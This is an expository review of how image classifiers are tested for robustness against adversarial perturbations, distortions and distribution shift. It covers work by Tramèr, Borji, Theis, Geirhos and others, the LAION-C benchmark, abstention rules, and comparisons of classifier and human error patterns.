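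*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the useful patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people can see what the classifier uses, but they would not let a slight change to the whiskers outweigh the rest of the animal.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether the invisible patterns are useful in general. They trained networks on versions of CIFAR-10 pictures containing only the invisible patterns or only the visible features, using one method that learned from labels and three that did not. They then compared each network's accuracy with that of a network trained by the same method on the ordinary pictures. Every method kept at least 79% of that accuracy when trained on the visible features. When trained on the invisible patterns, the method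 that used labels still worked well, but one of the others kept only 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the patterns are shortcuts tied to training with labels. Their work is good evidence that these patterns contain less information than visible features do. But most classifiers are trained with labels, so their developers still have to decide whether to allow such shortcuts.

Li and colleagues cast more serious doubt on a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a training set limited to the features of an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on that set seemed to produce another resistant network, but Li and colleagues found that it had little resistance to stronger attacks, and even less when they trained networks without labels. Removing the invisible patterns from the training pictures therefore does not reliably make a classifier resist attacks.

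### Changes that the classifier misses

A classifier can also be too stable. Tramèr and colleagues write O(x) for the label that people would give a picture, with O(x) = ⊥ if they could not give it any. They study altered pictures for which

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

In these cases, the image has been changed so that people see a different object, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues described such cases in 2019 without limiting the size of the change, and looked at a network's internal layers instead of its final answer. The limit is necessary for final answers because every ordinary mistake would otherwise qualify. For example, if a network reads a handwritten 3 as an 8, one could call that 3 a heavily altered 8.

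Tramèr and colleagues show why no fixed limit ε on the size of a change can match human judgement. They replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ₂ norm of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the goldfinch looked unchanged. A classifier that ignores all changes of that size will miss the pineapple, while one that responds to all of them will respond to noise that people can't see. The problem is worst for small objects, because covering one up changes few pixels.

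For a single picture x with the label y, the largest safe limit depends on the smallest change that gives it another class:

ε*(x) = min{‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥}.

Setting ε above ε*(x) requires the classifier to be wrong about some pictures, while setting it below ε*(x) may leave the classifier failing on larger changes that people would find harmless. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance, one by which pictures of the same class are always closer together than pictures of different classes, is as hard as solving the classification problem. With such a measure, someone could classify every new picture by storing one labelled picture from each class and using the label of the nearest one.

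They tested the effect on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They altered digits within fixed limits, some with a program and some by hand, and asked 40 people to classify them along with unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit. Within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 (40% of the range from black to white), the program succeeded on 37% of digits and a researcher working by hand succeeded on 88%. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed instead, the program succeeded on 55%, and the successful alterations changed about 26 pixels on average.

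One of the tested classifiers was mathematically guaranteed to give the correct original label for 87% of the test digits after any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label even when people no longer thought it was right.

Classifiers that resisted invisible changes generally did worse on these digits than an undefended one. Among the digits that people read differently after a change of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. This set was small because most changes of that size had not altered what people saw. But the researchers also trained a series of networks with different limits on the size of the change, and agreement with people fell as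 the limit rose. Networks trained with a limit below 0.1 already did worse than the undefended one.

Such a classifier can still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains few ambiguous ones. Its makers centred and cleaned the digits, which left some crude clues intact. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. People would hardly use this clue, but changing each pixel by 0.4 does not remove it. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

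Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone had built classifiers that resisted large changes to the images. They expected the same conflict to appear on photographs once photo classifiers became resistant enough.

### Test pictures that people misread too

Some evidence of this appeared four years later on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 attacked pictures in the standard test with the limit of 8/255. The previous best was about 71%. On unattacked pictures it scored 93.68%, while the best ordinary classifiers scored close to 100%.

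The researchers then examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that it got wrong. Three people and the language model GPT-4 classified each one and said whether their confidence was high or low. The people averaged about 64%. If they would also have recognised all 7,371 pictures that the classifier got right, their accuracy on the full test would be

(7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%.

All three people did at least 21% worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the fact that the originals were small and blurry does not explain most of the loss.

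Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if two of the four raters got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Many of them showed no clear object. In 39% of them, the classifier and most raters chose the same wrong class, for instance because an animal now looked like a different one. A test that keeps the original labels counts all 727 as errors, although a classifier that agreed with people would also fail on most of them.

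Removing the invalid pictures raises the classifier's score by about six points, to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%. That leaves a gap of 17 points. Most of the classifier's errors were on pictures that people could still read.

The human figures are rough because all three participants belonged to the research team and saw only the pictures that the classifier got wrong. The list of invalid pictures also depends on the classifier, because the attack computes its changes separately for each classifier. A less resistant classifier usually fails after changes that people do not notice, so the same limit of 8/255 may produce hardly any invalid pictures for it. Teams comparing several classifiers would need people to check the pictures made for each.

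The researchers also projected how accuracy would grow with larger networks and more training data. Projected accuracy levelled off near 90%, close to the human estimate, but that estimate came from only three participants, so the match could be partly luck. Reaching human accuracy by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use. They concluded that progress would have to come from better training methods and network designs, and from attacks that leave the object recognisable.

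### When people make the same mistakes

Attacks designed only to fool classifiers can also change what people see. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Elsayed and colleagues made pictures that fooled ordinary networks. The study found that the pictures also misled people, but only when they had limited time to look.

A later experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, described in the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, produced a stronger effect. They trained networks to resist attacks that make small changes to an image, then altered photographs until those networks changed their answers. The alterations had an ℓ₂ norm of at most 30, while two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People who saw the altered photographs for up to 0.8 seconds often changed their answers too, but random changes of the same size had no effect on people's answers. According to Bartoldson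 and colleagues, people may misread pictures like these even with extra time.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants classifiers to resemble people, because it suggests that training against invisible changes makes a network rely on features that people also use. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the goal as a classifier whose answer changes only when a person's would too. The MNIST experiment, in which resistant networks missed changes that people noticed, doesn't contradict this, because it tested something different. Gaziv and colleagues tested whether people notice changes that affect the network, while Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the network responds to changes that affect people.

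People are also harder to use as a standard when they all make the same mistake. A driver who misreads an altered sign at a glance can look again, but if drivers still misread it after looking carefully, the standards disagree about the label. If a photograph of a horse is altered so that everyone sees a deer, the correct label is "deer" under the human standard and "horse" under the stable-cause standard. A classifier that still answers "horse" may have found real evidence that people overlooked, or it may have failed to respond to a visible change. We cannot tell which from the picture alone, so it is sensible to leave such pictures out of the test, as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

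### Confident answers to unreadable pictures

In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that meant nothing to people but that a trained network assigned to familiar classes with high confidence. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies a related failure that begins with a real photograph. The classifier labels the photograph correctly, and the alteration has to be large instead of small:

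‖x* − x‖ ≥ ε and f(x*) = f(x).

On CIFAR-10, the photographs dissolved into coloured noise while the network kept its original answer with a confidence of almost 100%.

Earlier papers on such pictures had assumed that people could not identify what they showed. Borji tested this, but only in a pilot with five participants, who chose among the class names or answered "cannot tell". The middle column of the table gives the size of the change as the typical change to each pixel value.

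| ℓ₂ norm of the change | Typical change, as a share of the full range | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 88% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% |
| 8 | 14% | 37% |
| 12 | 22% | 9% |
| 16 | 29% | 8% |

The network's accuracy was 100% in every row because Borji kept only the pictures it still labelled correctly. The 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12 (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). The pilot therefore cannot measure people's accuracy precisely, but it is fairly good evidence that these participants could not identify most of the pictures with the strongest alterations. They answered "cannot tell" on more than three-quarters of the pictures in the last two rows.

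The pictures evidently still contained some information about the class that networks could use and people could not. A second network that was not used to make them recognised 48.5% of them when the changes were strongest, compared with 14.5% of photographs with an equal amount of random noise. With larger photographs from ImageNet, the second network's accuracy fell almost to zero as the changes grew, so the first network was probably responding to patterns that only it had learned.

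A network trained against invisible changes kept 45% accuracy under an ordinary attack but was just as vulnerable to these large alterations as an undefended network. Handling both problems requires a separate remedy for each.

### Rules for abstaining

Under the human standard, a classifier should abstain when a picture is unreadable. An ordinary classifier whose only classes are cat and dog cannot abstain, because the probabilities it assigns to the two must add up to 100%, even for an image of random noise.

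The simplest remedy is to have the classifier answer only if its highest probability is at least some threshold τ. Suppose it gets 60 of 1,000 ordinary photographs wrong, and the team is willing to go without answers for 5% of them. The team ranks the photographs by their highest probability and sets τ just above the 50th lowest, which might be 0.70. If 25 of those 50 answers would have been wrong, the classifier makes 35 errors in 950 answers, and its error rate falls from 6% to about 3.7%.

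The team can also derive the threshold from costs. If a wrong answer costs C, an abstention costs A and the highest probability is p, answering is better when (1 − p)·C < A, or

p > 1 − A/C.

If misreading a road sign is 20 times as bad as slowing down for an unclear one, a self-driving car should act on the classifier's answer only when that answer is more than 95% likely to be correct. For a wildlife survey, where a wrong label does little harm, a threshold of 60% might be enough.

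Both rules assume that the classifier is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This is often true of ordinary photographs, but it fails completely on Borji's altered pictures. He set a threshold that would reject 5% of ordinary pictures, and it rejected none of the altered ones and none of the ordinary adversarial examples he tried. It rejected 53% of photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A standard check of whether confidence matches accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it counted the answers to the unreadable pictures as correct.

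Borji had more success with a detector that uses the network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. It measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures, relative to how much each feature normally varies. A deviation of 0.5 therefore counts for more in a feature that usually varies by 0.1 than in one that varies by 1. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, this detector rejected all the altered pictures and 70% of the house numbers. But when Borji altered the pictures to evade the detector, it rejected none of them, and the network still gave its original answers. With a small vision transformer, the detector rejected at most half of the pictures even when Borji made no attempt to evade it.

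A feature-based detector may therefore be useful for a camera trap that sometimes produces faulty frames, since a broken sensor does not adapt to the detector. The detector offers little protection against attackers who adapt to it. Even without attackers, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. If 100 of 10,000 frames are static and the detector catches them all, a 5% false-alarm rate also removes 495 good frames, so about five in six of the removed frames are good.

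### Why the probability of a picture is a poor guide

A generative model can assign every possible picture a probability P(x) of appearing among natural photographs, but a low P(x) is not a good criterion for when a classifier should abstain. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) explains why with the example of a coin that lands heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect that something was wrong with the coin. Similarly, models of natural photographs generally give a flat grey image a high probability, although such photographs are rare.

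A natural correction is to require a typical probability instead of a high one, since real photographs should have a value of −log₂ P(x) close to the average. This excludes the flat image, but it still accepts unrealistic pictures whose value happens to be near the average. For example, every sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has the same probability, so 1,000 heads passes the test.

Theis argues that both methods answer the wrong question. They measure how probable the picture is if it came from the model, whereas the problem is to decide whether it came from the model at all. His proposed score is

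U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x),

where K(x) is the picture's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest program). The first term is the number of bits needed to store the picture with a code designed for photographs. If the picture really is a typical product of the model, no program should describe it in many fewer bits, so U should be close to zero. A high score means that some other explanation describes the picture more briefly.

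The following invented figures, all in bits, show how the score works for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Picture | −log₂ P(x) | K(x) | U(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 485,000 | 485,000 | 0 |
| Detailed photograph of gravel | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Flat grey | 50,000 | 200 | 49,800 |
| Static | 1,500,000 | 1,204,000 | 296,000 |
| 30% static, 70% flat grey | 485,000 | 361,000 | 124,000 |

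A limit on probability could exclude the full frame of static, but it would let through the flat image and the mixture. The mixture has the same probability as the ordinary photograph, so no rule based on P(x) alone can distinguish the two. The score U separates both photographs from the other three pictures.

Nobody can compute K(x) exactly, so any practical version needs a substitute. Theis cites 2020 work that used the image's size as a PNG file. Generative models had been assigning some unfamiliar datasets higher probabilities than the datasets they were trained on, and this correction almost eliminated the problem. Such a crude substitute working is encouraging, but the researchers tested it on existing datasets. Theis warns that weaknesses in a measure of realism often appear only when someone optimises images against it, as happened with Borji's detector.

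Realism also differs from recognisability. Theis defines realism by how a picture came about, relative to a chosen population, so a handwritten digit is realistic among handwritten digits but not among natural photographs. He imagines an ideal observer who would notice flaws that people miss. A cartoon fox is therefore unrealistic as a photograph, though people can easily name it, and a photograph of an empty beach is realistic but contains no animal to classify. A team that wants its classifier to recognise cartoons should not make it abstain whenever a picture doesn't look like a photograph. The classifier should instead abstain when people would find nothing to name in the picture, and the team has to check this rule on the sketches and foggy scenes it wants the classifier to label.

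## Testing a classifier against the chosen target

Suppose the road-sign team has chosen which changes its classifier must handle and now wants to test one that somebody else trained. A high score in fog could mean that the classifier handles poor visibility in general, or only that its training pictures included plenty of fog. General ability would suggest that it can also handle sleet and smoke, but training on fog might not help with either. The team therefore has to find out what the classifier was trained on, then choose a score and decide whether to compare the classifier with people.

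### Whether the shift is new to the classifier

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that training on one distortion can do little to help a network with another. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet pictures in 16 classes, using a different distortion for each network. These networks consistently outperformed people on the distortion they were trained on. To people, salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks much like uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did little better than chance on uniform noise.

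Networks trained on a wider range of distortions still did poorly on a distortion they had not been trained on. The researchers trained two more networks on every type of picture in the experiment except one of the two kinds of noise. Both did well on the types they were trained on, but recognised only about 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing noise. Guessing would get 6.25% right, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. These networks were small by today's standards and their training set was about a fifth the size of ImageNet, so larger ones may apply more of what they learn to new distortions. A tester still has to know whether the training pictures included the distortion being tested.

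This is hard to establish for classifiers trained on pictures from the web. Li and colleagues had found that LAION contains pictures like those in ImageNet-C, so they built a new test, LAION-C, from six distortions that they thought too strange to turn up there:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitched moves parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colours out of line.
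- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short coloured strokes.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

The researchers argue that the six distortions are new partly because classifiers do much worse on them than on ImageNet-C. This is weak evidence by itself, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys the information needed to recognise anything. To check for this, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on LAION, on about 336,000 images with the six distortions.

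| Distortion | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The distorted pictures evidently still contained plenty of information that the classifier had not learned to use, which supports the claim that most of the distortions were new to it. The evidence is less clear for the checkerboard, on which the classifier scored 88.2% without practice, either because it handles uneven lighting well or because its training pictures included something similar. The averages before practice for shapes and stickers are also uncertain, because they are given as 64% and 25% but the paper's breakdown by strength implies about 12% and 45%.

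The table also shows how much a leaked test can mislead. Anyone who saw only the 93.6% for vertical lines might conclude that the classifier handles strange distortions in general, when it had been trained on this one. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C for this reason, but nobody can enforce that, and public tests tend to end up on web pages that are later used for training.

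However, overlap between training and test pictures may not fully explain CLIP's robustness. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed from CLIP's training data the pictures that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own pictures are, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the tests but stayed high overall, and the retrained model was still far more robust than ImageNet-trained models of matching performance. By instead removing the pictures least like the tests, the researchers found a set of 100 million pictures, a quarter of the original collection, that was enough to match CLIP's original performance on the tests.

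This is good evidence that CLIP does not depend on near-copies of the test pictures. It is weaker evidence that CLIP can handle kinds of pictures it has never seen, because removing the closest matches to a set of sketches can leave many other sketches in the training data. The tests that Mayilvahanan and colleagues list include sketches, other renditions and unusual photographs, but not ImageNet-C, so the experiment does not show how much of CLIP's resistance to blur and noise comes from seeing them in training.

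A team testing a classifier should therefore check whether the training data included the test pictures themselves or other pictures of the same kind, such as other foggy roads. If it included the test pictures, the score is invalid, and the surest remedy is to take new photographs after training has finished. If it included only other pictures of foggy roads, the score is a fair measure of performance in fog but weak evidence of performance in weather missing from the training data.

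### Allowing for accuracy on ordinary pictures

Classifiers that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on shifted ones too. A new training method can therefore appear to make a classifier robust when it has only made it better in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by proposing a score called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures).

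β gives the accuracy under the shift expected of a standard classifier with the same accuracy on ordinary pictures as the one being tested. Researchers estimate it by testing many standard classifiers and fitting a curve to the results. If a classifier scores 85% on ordinary pictures, and the curve predicts 67% under the shift but the classifier scores 74%, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points.

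Two vision transformers in Li and colleagues' results show why this is useful. They scored 85.4% and 85.5% on ImageNet, so any smooth curve relating ImageNet accuracy to LAION-C accuracy would predict almost the same LAION-C score for both. Instead, they scored 36.4% and 47.1%. The weaker one had been trained on LAION, which suggests that training on a huge collection of web images does not guarantee robustness to strange distortions. But it also divided images into larger patches, which may account for some of the difference.

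Effective robustness is better for comparing training methods than for deciding which classifier to use. A classifier that scores 60% in clear air and 50% in fog might be well above the curve, while one that scores 90% and 75% is on it. The road-sign team should still choose the second classifier, because it reads more signs in both conditions. Comparisons using the curve can also be unfair when classifiers were trained on different data. ImageNet's test pictures closely resemble the training pictures of an ImageNet classifier, but they may be a shift for a model trained on pictures from the web. Such a model can have high effective robustness partly because it scores lower on the "ordinary" pictures than it would on pictures like those it was trained on.

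### Comparing accuracy with people's at every strength

If the team has chosen human judgement as its standard, it needs to know how the classifier compares with people. Average accuracy can hide a failure, because a classifier may make up for errors under light distortion, where people do well, by beating them under heavy distortion. Shen and colleagues designed two scores that separate the two. They plot people's accuracy h(v) and the classifier's accuracy m(v) against the amount of visual change v, using the Δv scale, which runs from 0 to 1. They then calculate

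human-relative index = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv,

superiority index = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫ m(v) dv.

The human-relative index is 1 if the classifier does at least as well as people at every strength. The superiority index is 0 if the classifier never does better than people.

Suppose people score 90% over the lighter half of the scale and 60% over the heavier half, while a classifier scores 80% and 70%. Both average 75%. People lead by 10 points over the lighter half, which is 5 points averaged over the whole scale, so the human-relative index is 1 − 5/75 ≈ 0.93. The classifier leads by the same amount over the heavier half, so its superiority index is 5/75 ≈ 0.07. The human-relative index is the relevant one for a team that wants a classifier to handle everything people can handle, because the classifier's better results under heavy distortion do not make up for its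 worse results under light distortion.

Shen and colleagues applied the scores to 21 networks and 14 corruptions. No network matched people's accuracy across the whole scale, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people only at a Δv above about 0.85. This would have been hard to see with ImageNet-C, which has almost no pictures with Gaussian noise below a Δv of 0.5. It covers 44% of the scale for Gaussian noise and 33% for motion blur. These gaps in coverage also affect rankings. Two networks with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures had different accuracies over the full scale.

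Three networks matched people on consistency, meaning how often the answer stays the same after the picture changes. The comparison favors the networks, because human consistency was measured between different people, while each network's answers were compared with its own earlier ones.

The indices weight every part of the scale equally, including very heavy distortion. Shen and colleagues point out that a team can change the weights, for example by giving heavy snow more weight for a classifier that will work in the Arctic. A team can also leave out distortion beyond the human-tolerated range.

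A team needs to test a classifier separately on each type of noise, because most networks did better with heavy uniform noise than with heavy Gaussian noise. It can reuse people's results from one type of noise when it tests another.

Developers can raise these scores by training on the test's corruptions, as they can with LAION-C. Shen and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 a little further on versions of about 12,000 training photographs with the same corruptions, and its human-relative index for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77. This helps a team that expects that kind of blur, but the 2018 experiments with noise are a reason not to assume that it helps with anything else.

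### Whether people and classifiers make the same errors

Two observers with the same accuracy can misclassify entirely different pictures. Error consistency (κ) measures how much their errors overlap. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) used it to compare 52 networks with people.

The calculation begins with the share of pictures on which the observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement is inevitable. If a person is right 80% of the time and a classifier 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

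p_e = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most that would be possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the agreement that researchers actually observe. If the person and the classifier agree on 80% of the pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.74) / 0.26 ≈ 0.23. An agreement of 80% sounds high, but most of it comes from both being right most of the time.

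For 100 pictures, these figures mean that both observers are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5. Only the person is wrong on 15, and only the classifier is wrong on 5. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about two pictures, so their errors overlap somewhat, though not much.

Even the greatest possible overlap in their errors would not give a κ of 1 in this example. The person makes 20 errors and the classifier only 10, so they must disagree on at least 10 pictures. The highest possible agreement is 90%, which gives a κ of about 0.62. Comparing the κ of two classifiers can therefore mislead if their accuracies are not similar.

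Mixing easy and hard pictures can also make κ misleading. Suppose a person and a classifier are both right on every clear picture, and each is right on a random half of the distorted ones. Their errors on the distorted pictures are unrelated, so κ for those pictures is 0. But if a researcher combines equal numbers of clear and distorted pictures, each observer is right on 75% of them, the two agree on 75%, and κ is 0.33. Geirhos and colleagues avoided this by calculating κ separately for each condition and averaging the results.

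κ does not account for which wrong answer each observer gives. Xu and colleagues also measure how often two observers choose the same class when both are wrong. When contrast was strongly reduced, people tended to misclassify the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer.

### The record from 2018 to 2025

Many studies have compared people and classifiers on distorted pictures. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies differed in how long people could look and in whose accuracy counted as human performance.

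| Study | Changes tested | People | Viewing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | 12 distortions | 82,880 answers, usually five or six people per distortion | 200 milliseconds | People ahead on nearly all |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | 17 sets of pictures | 85,120 answers from 90 people | 200 milliseconds | Best networks ahead on 12 sets, people on 5 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2024 | 14 corruptions | 7,718 people online | 200 milliseconds | No network matches average accuracy at every strength |
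| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 6 strange distortions | 11,400 answers from 19 people | 2.5 seconds | Best networks roughly equal or beat the best person |

In 2018 the three networks matched people only on small changes of colour, such as conversion to greyscale. People had a small lead on three other distortions, including low contrast, and a larger lead on the rest, including uniform noise, blur and rotation. Three years later some networks beat people on average across all 17 sets. The largest gains came from training on more pictures, not from new designs. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on about 300 million pictures, did much better than people overall. Training against adversarial changes made networks worse, with a 50% drop in accuracy when a picture was turned by 90 degrees.

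In 2021, people were still more robust than networks on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures. More accurate networks made more human-like errors (higher κ) on these five sets, but not on the other 12. Part of this difference may be arithmetic, because a network that is less accurate than people can share more of their errors as it improves, but once it passes them it makes too few errors to share.

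The networks' errors resembled one another much more than they resembled people's errors. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the training pictures cause this similarity. In their comparison, two networks of the same design trained on different pictures made less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same pictures. A team that uses a second classifier to check the first should therefore choose one trained on different pictures.

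In the LAION-C experiment, people could look at each image for 2.5 seconds instead of a fifth of a second, then had another two seconds to choose among 16 icons, with small bonuses for high accuracy. These conditions make it a fairer test of what people can do. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion. The last column shows the best result for each distortion among the classifiers in the paper's main table, so it combines results from several classifiers.

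| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |

The classifiers' lead is very large for shapes and the checkerboard, and large for stickers. The scores in the first three rows are too close to conclude much from. Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so the "best person" varies between rows and is picked from perhaps six people. With 300 pictures, a score of 58% has a margin of error of five to six points. The best person's lead on mosaics could easily be luck.

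Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose chatbots from 2024. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0%. The best single classifier averaged 67.5%.

κ between people and classifiers ranges from 0 to 0.4 in the paper's text, but from 0.15 to 0.45 in a caption. Li and colleagues conclude that classifiers have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But no two people saw the same picture, so the experiment can't measure how much people agree with one another on LAION-C. Wolff and colleagues reported that the average κ between two people was only 0.43 on the 17 sets from 2021. A κ of 0.4 between a person and a classifier may therefore be quite close to the agreement between two people, though a κ near 0 probably isn't.

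### Comparisons from 2026

Xu and colleagues used the 2021 data to test convolutional networks, vision transformers, and models such as CLIP that learn from images and text. People's errors agreed more with other people's errors than with those of almost any model. The models trained on images and text were the most human-like overall. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers on pictures that people found moderately difficult, but not on those they found very difficult. A tester who reports a single figure for human-likeness would miss this difference.

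*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines the direction of errors. If a classifier calls 30% of cats "dog" but only 10% of dogs "cat", the confusion is lopsided by 20 percentage points. With 16 classes there are 120 such pairs. In the 2018 data, people's confusions were lopsided for more pairs than networks' were (71% against 54%), but by a smaller average amount (about 4 points against 14). Networks tend to concentrate their answers on a few classes. In 2018, for example, a ResNet answered "bottle" for almost every picture with strong uniform noise.

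A road-sign classifier could default to "no stop required" in thick fog. Average accuracy would not reveal this, but a table showing which signs the classifier mistakes for which others would.

Training on distortions made the networks more accurate than people and removed the large lopsided confusions, but the networks still lacked the human pattern of small lopsided confusions spread over many pairs. Part of this remaining difference may come from the networks' low error rate, because the measure counts a pair as lopsided if the two directions differ at all, and a network that makes few errors will have fewer such pairs. A low error rate cannot explain the results for the original three networks, which were about as accurate as people and still had far fewer lopsided pairs.

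People have also stayed ahead of models on some tasks outside the usual tests. Ollikka and colleagues found that people with unlimited time were far better than five networks at recognising objects in unusual poses. In *DistortBench* (2026), the task was to name the distortion instead of the object. People correctly identified over-smoothed pictures 83.3% of the time, compared with an average of 26.2% for vision-language models. The human figure is only a rough indication, because it comes from three people and 256 pictures spread over 27 distortions, fewer than ten per distortion.

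The pose comparison dates from 2024, and Xu and colleagues tested none of the leading models of 2026. These results describe the models tested and don't establish limits on what current models can do. A team that cares about overturned signs should photograph some and test its own classifier on the photos.

### Strange distortions and likely ones

A distortion that is new to web-trained classifiers is usually useless as a sample of the real world. For example, a distortion might replace parts of a road with small photographs of similar colour, which cameras do not do. Fog does occur, but the web is full of foggy pictures, so it is not new to these classifiers. Li and colleagues accept this trade-off and offer LAION-C as a stand-in for unforeseen challenges.

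Testing a classifier on strange distortions would be valuable if success on them predicted success on likely ones, but the evidence for this is only moderate. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of models came in the same order on both. Choosing between two of these models by their LAION-C scores would therefore give the worse one for ordinary corruptions about one time in six. Both tests also use computer-altered pictures, and neither includes new cameras, new places or unusual poses.

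The trade-off matters less to a team that knows its target. If a classifier must read signs in fog, the team can legitimately train it on images with fog, as long as it is tested on photographs it was not trained on.

Novelty matters for conditions the team has not thought of. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of confetti. Someone who has never been in a shower of it can still recognise objects at a carnival, and a self-driving car should be able to as well. The team could estimate how well its classifier handles unforeseen conditions by repeating their experiment with more realistic changes. It could train on fog, rain and low sun, test on snow, and then repeat the test leaving out each of the other conditions in turn. If accuracy on the missing condition is always close to guessing, the team should not expect the finished classifier to handle unforeseen conditions such as confetti.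 The team can still train the final version on all the conditions.

For most purposes, testing a classifier on conditions left out of its training data, such as snow, is better than testing it on LAION-C, because drivers encounter those conditions. This requires control over the training data. A team that buys a classifier trained on the web can't remove the snow pictures from its training data, so it would have to test on strange distortions or on conditions so recent or local that few pictures of them exist.

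### Scores above the human level

Once classifiers beat people, the human standard becomes only a minimum. A classifier should still recognise what people recognise, but matching them is no reason to stop improving it. The human-relative index already reflects this, since it cannot rise above 1 and any further advantage appears only in the superiority index.

Testing a classifier beyond the human level requires labels that don't depend on people reading the test image. A synthetically distorted image can keep the label of the original photograph, and a biopsy can provide the label for a photograph of a mole. If a real sign is photographed in fog so thick that nobody can read it, the team would need to return on a clear day or look the sign up on a map.

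Li and colleagues argue that better scores now indicate less human-like vision, but their κ values are weaker support for this than they seem. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person scored 53.1% and the best classifier 98.6%. With those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.03 over the whole set, however similar the two observers are, because the classifier makes so few errors. A low κ there shows only that the classifier is more accurate.

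The stickers are more convincing evidence. They cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, yet some classifiers still give the right answer when people cannot. Li and colleagues think these classifiers use visible parts of the background, such as water around a hidden boat. They did not test this directly, but someone could cover the object completely, or move it to a different background, and check whether the answer changes.

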